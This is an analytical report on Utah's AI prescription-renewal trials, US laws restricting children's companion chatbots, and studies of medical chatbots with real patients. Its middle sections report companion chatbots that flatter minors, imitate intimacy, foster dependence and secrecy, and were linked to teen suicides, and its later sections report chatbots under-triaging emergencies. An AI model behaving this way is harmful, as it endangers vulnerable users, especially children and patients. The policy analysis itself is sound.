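Suppose that doctors review n renewals and find no serious error. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because the reviewers may simply have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

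If 250 renewals contain no serious errors, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. The limit is 3% after 100 such renewals and 0.3% after 1,000. A first phase of 250 renewals can therefore expose software that often makes serious errors, but it can easily miss a serious error that occurs once in several hundred renewals.

These limits assume that later patients resemble the first ones and that reviewers recognise every serious error. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors and find none in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 2.4%.

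The last phase has a different weakness, which is that random checks can be slow to catch rare errors. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and doctors check a random 10%. Only about one renewal in 10,000 would be both wrong and checked. On average, about 10,000 renewals would pass before an error appeared in the sample, and by then about ten patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. If doctors checked only 5%, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, the averages would be 20,000 renewals and twenty patients.

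Doctors could find errors sooner by checking a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs, such as blood thinners, and a smaller share of those for vitamins. Pharmacists and patients may also notice mistakes that the sample misses. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of to the state, but it might not hear about a patient who falls ill and goes to a hospital where the staff don't know where the renewal came from.

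### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the trial only after it had begun, and in a letter of 20 April it recommended suspending the trial immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary, and make sure the drug still works. Without that assessment, the board warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

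The heads of the licensing division and the AI office refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the trial if the software missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and offered to review the data with its members.

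This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main argument. That argument applies most strongly to the later phases, when nobody would assess the patient before a prescription was renewed.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that argument more directly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which lists what the software may miss when it has Surescripts data but not the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it may not show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week, or that a patient on antidepressants has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

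The memo's defence is that ordinary renewals often involve little checking too. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Online doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah's pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without a prescriber's approval. If the board compares the software with a careful doctor who has the whole record, its benchmark is care that many patients do not get.

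But the office admitted that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The office also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which Doctronic's service treats.

The office considered requiring access to each patient's medical record, or a free video visit with a clinician, before the software could renew a prescription. It rejected this because many people who might benefit have no regular doctor. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah don't have one. Instead, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of those options and record the reason when a patient declines.

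The memo also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent falls in neurological function and planned operations, and escalate if the patient reported any. Patients would need to see a doctor after about 90 days and have up-to-date laboratory results on file. The office had played down the need for full records partly because the list excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list weakens that argument.

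Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, have since come off the list. The removals support the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier, but they also show that the state could correct the list while doctors were still approving every renewal.

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension in May. It warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the software recommends, and asked for records of when they overrule it. It also asked for clear disclosure to patients, records that investigators could use after an error, and coordination with federal regulators. Utah could adopt all of these measures and continue the trial, and the agreement already requires some of them. But the group also wanted a clinician to meaningfully review each patient's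 circumstances before taking responsibility for a renewal. That requirement would rule out the second and third phases.

### Independent evaluation and the widening of the trials

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, was less hostile. Her commentary appeared in JAMA Health Forum in March, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her view that the trial "deserves thoughtful analysis". She welcomed its attempt to help people who struggle to get renewals, but worried that they would lose a chance for preventive care. She was also concerned that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability even though the company had malpractice insurance.

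Her strongest criticism concerned the evidence. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that little was known about the software's performance before the launch, and that there were no plans to evaluate it independently or to publish Doctronic's own findings. The state has since published the five-month results and started an outside evaluation, and Mello now sits on its healthcare AI advisory group. Until that evaluation is finished, most of the evidence will still come from Doctronic itself.

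Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company gradually changes or expands a system after a regulator has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hoped to add some injected drugs once the software had proved safe. The other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious.

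Such tuning could help patients, but it would make the earlier results less informative. A system that escalates fewer cases may approve some it should not. If Doctronic makes a large change after doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions, those reviews apply to the old version. Restarting the count for the drugs the change affects would be safest.

Utah has approved other trials. Legion Health's software renews only certain psychiatric drugs, including common antidepressants but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla Health's app goes further than either renewal service because it can issue new prescriptions for acne.

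| Company | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Final phase | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% monthly | At least 95% |

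Legion's standard allows no more than four disagreements in its first 250 requests, which means at least 98.4% agreement. Doctronic's 91% would fall short, as would the 97% that includes second opinions. But if two doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, a competent doctor would fail too, and the company's reviewers would have a reason to approve doubtful cases. A better standard might set a strict limit on dangerous errors and allow more disagreement over minor ones.

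Nolla's first phase began on 5 October 2026, when it started issuing prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with a phone and answer questions about their health. The software then grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

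Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are mild, mainly redness, dryness and peeling. This is a reasonable case for starting with acne, and it may justify a first phase of only 100 patients. John Whyte of the American Medical Association objects that AI should have to meet very high standards to practise medicine on its own, and doubts that it can.

The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah trial requires at least 95% agreement, but 100 patients are too few to measure the rate precisely. If doctors agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

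Nolla's software must also catch every patient it is supposed to exclude, and a small trial provides little evidence that it will. If ten of the first 100 patients had a condition that ruled out treatment and the software caught all ten, it might still miss up to about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Before the app has any patients, engineers can test a simple rule, such as refusing anyone who reports a pregnancy, but they cannot as easily tell whether the software will recognise severe acne in every kind of photograph.

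The state handled Nolla's application differently from Doctronic's. Nolla met the medical board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The board and the AI office now have a joint working group, but some members still have doubts about the approach. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June, James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with how to use AI this way rather than whether to.

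In October the state also approved trials by August AI, which would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would plan pelvic-floor exercises for women. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI would start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, and that its agreement includes outside evaluation and better access to medical records. Neither trial had begun by 8 October, and both companies need written approval before reducing human review. The state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 other proposals.

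## Three views on whether children should talk to chatbots

In Utah, software may renew prescriptions on its own only after doctors have checked its work on real patients. Companies released chatbots to children without any such trial, so lawmakers are writing rules for products that most American teenagers already use.

Some people want to keep companion chatbots from minors until companies can show that the chatbots are safe. Others would let minors use them if companies make clear that the chatbot is not human, respond to signs of suicide and give parents some control. Civil-liberties groups and some technology advocates warn that bans and age checks would reduce privacy, restrict free speech and cut some children off from help they cannot find elsewhere. The newest state laws combine elements of more than one of these positions.

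### Keeping companion chatbots from minors until they are safe

A companion chatbot can act as a child's friend, romantic partner or therapist at any hour, with no adult nearby. Common Sense Media and its allies argue that companies deliberately design these chatbots to imitate intimacy so that people keep talking, and that this endangers children, who become attached especially easily. They point to two American boys, Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and whose families have sued the companies. Supporters of restrictions want to act before researchers agree on how common such harm is, because they think the risk that a child who confides in a dangerous chatbot may die outweighs the help and fun children would miss while waiting for a safe one.

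The California bill AB 1064 came closest to this position. It would have banned companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, gives a closed list:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
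- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- holding erotic or sexually explicit conversations
- putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety
- putting the child's continued use ahead of any of these limits

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He argued that teenagers will grow up surrounded by AI, so they need to learn how it works and how to judge its output, which they can't do if the law keeps it from them. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign for the veto. Lobbying may explain why Newsom vetoed the bill, but that wouldn't make his objection wrong.

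The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which led the opposition, argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the bill's standard. Weight-loss tips that help most people might encourage someone with an eating disorder, and the chatbot would not know about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. A kind answer to a seven-year-old's question about Santa might put the child's beliefs ahead of the facts.

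Arithmetic supports part of this objection. A language model generates words by probability, so a company can make harmful replies rare but can hardly rule them out. By the 3/n rule used for Utah's renewals, a company would need about three million test conversations without a harmful reply to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. If minors then had ten million conversations with the chatbot, about ten could still include a harmful reply, and a court might well call those ten foreseeable.

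AB 1064 applied only to chatbots that remembered users to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about their feelings and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. Companies could perhaps have offered children a version without these features, but the industry association argued that nobody could separate a chatbot from the general-purpose model underneath it. Newsom's fear of a total ban was realistic if companies cannot switch off these features for minors, but exaggerated if they can.

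Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat, and it did so the following month. The company still has to work out which users are minors, and because it imposed the ban itself, it could reverse the policy at any time.

In Congress, the GUARD Act would make a similar ban national law. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Chatbots would also have to tell users of every age that they are not human and hold no professional credentials. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

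California has also imposed a four-year ban on making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, under a law called SB 867, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. A temporary ban suits an uncertain danger because it gives researchers time to study the toys. It is also easier to comply with than a ban on chatbots in general, because manufacturers know that a toy is for children and do not have to check anyone's age.

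### New York's ban on companion features

New York has restricted what chatbots may do with minors instead of barring minors from using them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026), Hochul said that minors would no longer have chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

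Under New York's law, a chatbot talking to a minor may not claim to be human or to have feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, flatter the user, or present opinions as its own. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) adds that the chatbot may not bring up the user's emotions more than answering the question requires. It also may not encourage secrecy or isolation, or help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law gives families no express right to sue.

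One of its strictest rules bars the chatbot from using anything a minor said about health, well-being or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl says on Monday that she has diabetes and asks on Tuesday what to eat before football practice, she must mention the diabetes again or she may get worse advice. The rule protects her privacy and makes it harder for the chatbot to act like an old friend, but it also keeps the chatbot from using facts that a good tutor or nurse would remember.

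The law applies to almost any chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive replies, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier draft because it would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and research assistants, which do not pose the dangers of a companion. The final version exempts tools for customer service, research or technical assistance if they cannot respond on other subjects. A tutoring program outside those exemptions can still teach minors, but its maker must stop it from claiming to be their teacher or flattering them. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that the law does not define flattery, so it is not yet clear how warm the program's praise can be.

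### What California's SB 243 requires

On the day he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom approved SB 243, which lets minors use companion chatbots under certain conditions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) works as follows:

1. The company running the service must decide whether its product is a companion chatbot, meaning one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex do not count.
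2. Before anyone can talk to the chatbot, the company must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the service must refer the user to a crisis line or a similar provider. The company must publish the details of its protocol online.
3. It must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. If the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must clearly tell the user that it is not.
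4. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to AI. By default, the service must remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
5. From 1 July 2027, the company must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals the service made and what protocols it has in place. The office will publish the data.
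6. Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243's crisis protocol applies to everyone, so a suicidal 15-year-old who claims to be 30 should still get a referral. The rules written for minors are weaker because they apply only when the company knows the user's age, and the law does not require the company to find out. A child could also talk for two hours and fifty minutes every evening without seeing a reminder to take a break.

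The annual figures will be hard to interpret. A service might report 10,000 referrals because it has many suicidal users, because its detector is very good, or because its detector reacts to harmless remarks. The service need not disclose how many people used it or how many suicidal users its detector missed.

New York's first companion law took much the same approach when it came into effect in November 2025. According to The Indian Express, it requires a notice at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours, and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Within a year, the state had decided that notices were not enough for minors.

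OpenAI also relies on safeguards for teenagers. Since September 2025 it has let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. In August 2026 it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

### Adam's Law joins two approaches

Newsom had promised to work on another bill after the veto, and on 10 September 2026 he signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, and its authors include the legislators behind both AB 1064 and SB 243. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI publicly supported it on the day of the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

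National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the new California law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with a much longer set. A company must determine users' ages by certain methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children in writing and record how it has reduced them.

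By default, a child may use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot may not send push notifications or keep a lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and a parent can block access for a child under 16. According to the State Senate's summary, the company must notify a parent if there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm.

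The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from, among other things, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or trying to diagnose or treat illness unless the product is a regulated medical one. These rules cover much of the same behaviour as AB 1064, but the legal test is more practical. A company that has taken reasonable measures does not break the law just because its chatbot produces one terrible answer, whereas the test under AB 1064 would have been whether anyone could have foreseen such an answer.

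That easier test depends on someone competent judging what is reasonable. At first companies will assess themselves, because the first independent audits of existing chatbots are not due until 1 January 2029. Companies must send a summary of each audit to the state's attorney general and publish a high-level summary online, but those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from both requirements until 2032. The exemption does a little to address the American Innovators Network's complaint, reported in the California Assembly's *SB 1119*, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. But it leaves parents with less information about small companies' chatbots, which can be just as dangerous to children.

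Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce also objected, calling the duties too prescriptive and burdensome. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said a closely related bill did not go far enough, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2023*.

Most duties in Adam's Law begin on 1 July 2027. After that date, children or their parents can sue over actual harm from violations of the rules on crisis response, default settings, parental controls and harmful chatbot conduct. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

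### The costs of bans and age checks

To treat minors differently, a company must first work out which users are minors, and that usually means checking adults too. An adult who wants to ask a chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection or a violent husband may have to show the company an identity document or their face, and may decide not to ask. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, makes this criticism of the KIDS Act, a federal package of children's online safety measures. Quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, he says the act would reduce privacy, free expression and people's ability to use the internet "without revealing sensitive data".

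Lawmakers have tried to protect privacy during age checks. New York requires companies to offer at least one way to check age that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check. In California, an operating system or app store will send the app only the user's age bracket, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). A chatbot company would then know that a user was, say, between 13 and 15, but not the user's name. If these methods work, they considerably weaken the privacy objection.

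The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, opposes the GUARD Act. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (ITIF, 2026) argues that the bill would violate free speech, copy the worst features of existing age-verification schemes and leave parents out of the decision. It also argues that minors would lose companions that could serve as their tutors, coaches or therapists.

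ITIF goes too far in calling the bill a complete ban on chatbots, because ITIF itself describes the bill as limiting chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support. A program that only explained algebra would presumably remain legal. Still, most popular chatbots will comfort a user who says her grandmother has just died, so a broad definition could keep minors from using much more than the apps Senator Hawley has in mind. Civil-liberties and privacy groups have also called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

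In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. A law against chatbots having erotic conversations with children would be much easier to defend in court than one against sympathetic conversations.

The hardest cases involve children with no adult they can safely ask. A boy whose father beats him may not want to confide first in a teacher, who might phone home. If the law bars him from a chatbot that asks how he is feeling, he may tell no one. He may also be in danger if the company alerts his parents when he mentions suicide, as Adam's Law requires in an emergency. But he would also be particularly vulnerable to a chatbot that encouraged him to depend on it and keep their conversations secret. His situation is a good reason to preserve access to information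 and crisis help, though a weaker reason to preserve access to a simulated girlfriend.

### Who must prove safety, and what parents may decide

AB 1064 would have put the burden of proof on companies by requiring them to rule out foreseeable harm before any child could use the product. SB 243 lets a company release its chatbot once it has a crisis protocol, and an injured user must then show that a violation caused the injury. Adam's Law requires a written risk assessment before release, but no regulator has to approve it. Opponents of bans would instead make the government show that a restriction prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks.

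Each approach favours one side while the evidence remains uncertain. Children may wait years for a useful product if companies must prove safety, or spend those years using a dangerous one if the government must prove harm.

The laws also give parents very different powers:

| Measure | What a minor may use | What a parent can decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, California | Only companions not foreseeably capable of the listed harms | Nothing | Vetoed October 2025 |
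| GUARD Act, federal | No AI companions | Nothing | Passed committee, not law |
| S9051B, New York | Chatbots without companion features | Nothing | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 243, California | Companions with notices and a crisis protocol | Nothing | In force |
| SB 1119, California | Companions with limits on time, memory and behaviour | Default settings, and access for under-16s | Most duties start 1 July 2027 |

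A rule that parents cannot waive protects children whose parents are busy, careless or unaware of what a chatbot does. This matters because many children never discuss AI safety with an adult. But the rule also overrules a mother who has tried a chatbot and believes it helps her autistic son practise conversation. Adam's Law gives her some choice and still protects children whose parents do nothing, because its protections are on unless a parent changes them.

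Parental control also has critics. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that another federal bill would have Congress choose one way of raising children for everyone. ITIF complains that the GUARD Act leaves parents out. Both would leave more of the decision to individual families, although a 17-year-old might reasonably want a say too.

### What has become law, and what other countries do

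Congress has not settled the matter. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026 (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote a rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, rejected the House bill the same day. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026) objects that the House removed the duty of care, a general legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to protect young users.

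On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously sent the senators' own bill to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee approved four proposals that day, including measures on AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Senators hoped to add a child-safety measure to the annual defence bill, but *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one that would help victims of sexual exploitation sue online platforms and would not regulate companion chatbots. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

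The KIDS Act would probably not replace stricter state laws even if it passed. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the revised text preserves more protective state laws, and advises companies not to expect a single national standard. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress on technology policy. According to Mondaq, state legislatures had already passed more than two dozen bills in 2026 on children's safety with social media and AI.

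Australia is stricter than most American states about social media. It bans social media for children under 16, as The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* mentions, but has not extended the ban to chatbots. Instead, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep sexual material, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, away from minors. These rules address the content of a conversation more than the child's relationship with the chatbot. They could stop a chatbot from sending a 13-year-old explicit messages, but would not necessarily stop it from telling her every night that nobody else understands her. New York and California have both tried to prevent that kind of manipulation.

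## How well medical AI performs with real patients and users

Emanuel's group and its critics disagree about whether AI's strong results on test cases carry over to real care. So far, those results have carried over only partly. AI often beats doctors at diagnosing from a written record, but people without medical training get much less help from a chatbot when they must describe the illness themselves and decide what to do. In Kenyan clinics, AI advice reduced the errors that reviewers found in clinicians' notes, but neither of two large studies found a clear improvement in patients' health.

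### Diagnosing from emergency records

On 30 April 2026, *Science* published a study in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than two experienced doctors. An early version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes 79 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and more than 80% of the time they could not tell whether a list came from a doctor or the model. The table shows how often the model's lists and each doctor's lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

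| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model led the better doctor by nine patients on arrival and three at admission. Two doctors are also too few to represent the profession.

In the study, o1 worked from text alone. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) notes that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Lee Schwamm pointed out that almost nobody writes some of these down. The written record also depends on a professional's decisions about what to ask and examine. The study therefore shows that o1 is very good at interpreting information that clinicians have gathered, but not that it could have gathered the information itself.

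Besides diagnosing patients, emergency doctors must decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whom to send home. The emergency experiment did not test those decisions. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model would probably have done worse with the much longer record of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

The team also tested o1-preview, an earlier version, on written cases. On five cases about managing patients, its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference sources. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

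Accuracy also varies widely between diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the admission records of 158 Chinese patients with rare blood diseases. The best model, o1-preview, included the right disease among ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases. All seven did poorly on four of the nine diseases. Records of those four contained fewer words that pointed to the diagnosis, and researchers had generally published less about them. A model's average score may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do with a patient whose illness is obscure or poorly described.

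### Why people get less from a chatbot than it knows

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well LLMs help when the person gathering the facts has no medical training. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what condition might be responsible and which of five levels of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

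When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. These people were no better than the comparison group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions.

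Much of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for missing facts, but these chatbots often answered without asking.

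People also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

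Neither the participants who used chatbots nor the comparison group were ill. People in real pain might describe it more fully or try harder to get the right answer, but since this limitation applies to both groups, it cannot easily explain why the chatbots helped no more than a web search.

Bean's team also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. This supports John Whyte and Eric Topol's complaint that success with simulated patients is weak evidence of success with real ones.

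A user who is sure of the wrong diagnosis may also mislead the model. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients using 1,273 cases from medical licensing questions. The patient described the case neutrally in one version, and in the other favoured a plausible but wrong explanation and stressed whatever seemed to support it, without leaving out the other details.

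The biased descriptions lowered accuracy in all six models, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64% to 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four answers, while GPT-4o fell only from 82% to 74%. Telling the models to look out for bias did not reliably help. When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, most of the systems gained 10 to 39 points.

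These patients were designed to be unusually stubborn, and Bean's results are a reason not to treat the exact percentages as estimates for real people. Still, the experiment suggests that one model could talk to a patient while another makes the diagnosis.

### Letting the software ask the questions

Newer studies have tried to fill in missing information by having AI interview the patient. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through Google's Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

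The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions that medical students learn and questions they chose themselves. For 517 people who had received a diagnosis from a clinician, the team asked doctors to read the conversations and list five possible diagnoses. The software's lists were significantly more likely than the doctors' to include the diagnosis the person had reported.

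This result is much stronger evidence for AI than one with invented patients, but it is not a full comparison with a doctor's appointment. The doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or misremembered. The study also scored only the software's list and did not assess what users did after reading it. It therefore offers a remedy for the first failure Bean found, in which people left out important facts, but not the second, in which they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

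*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system, with 100 adults. They chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic, and their doctors then received the conversation and AMIE's suggested diagnoses. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and put it among its first three suggestions in 75%.

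Reviewers who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they met the patients and could read AMIE's suggestions first. The study cannot show how well either would have done alone.

A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule. The study excluded emergencies, mental-health complaints, pregnant patients and people whose main language was not English, so its results may not hold for some of the patients who are hardest to assess.

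### Recognising an emergency

For many people who consult a chatbot, the exact diagnosis matters less than whether to go to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 questions. Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

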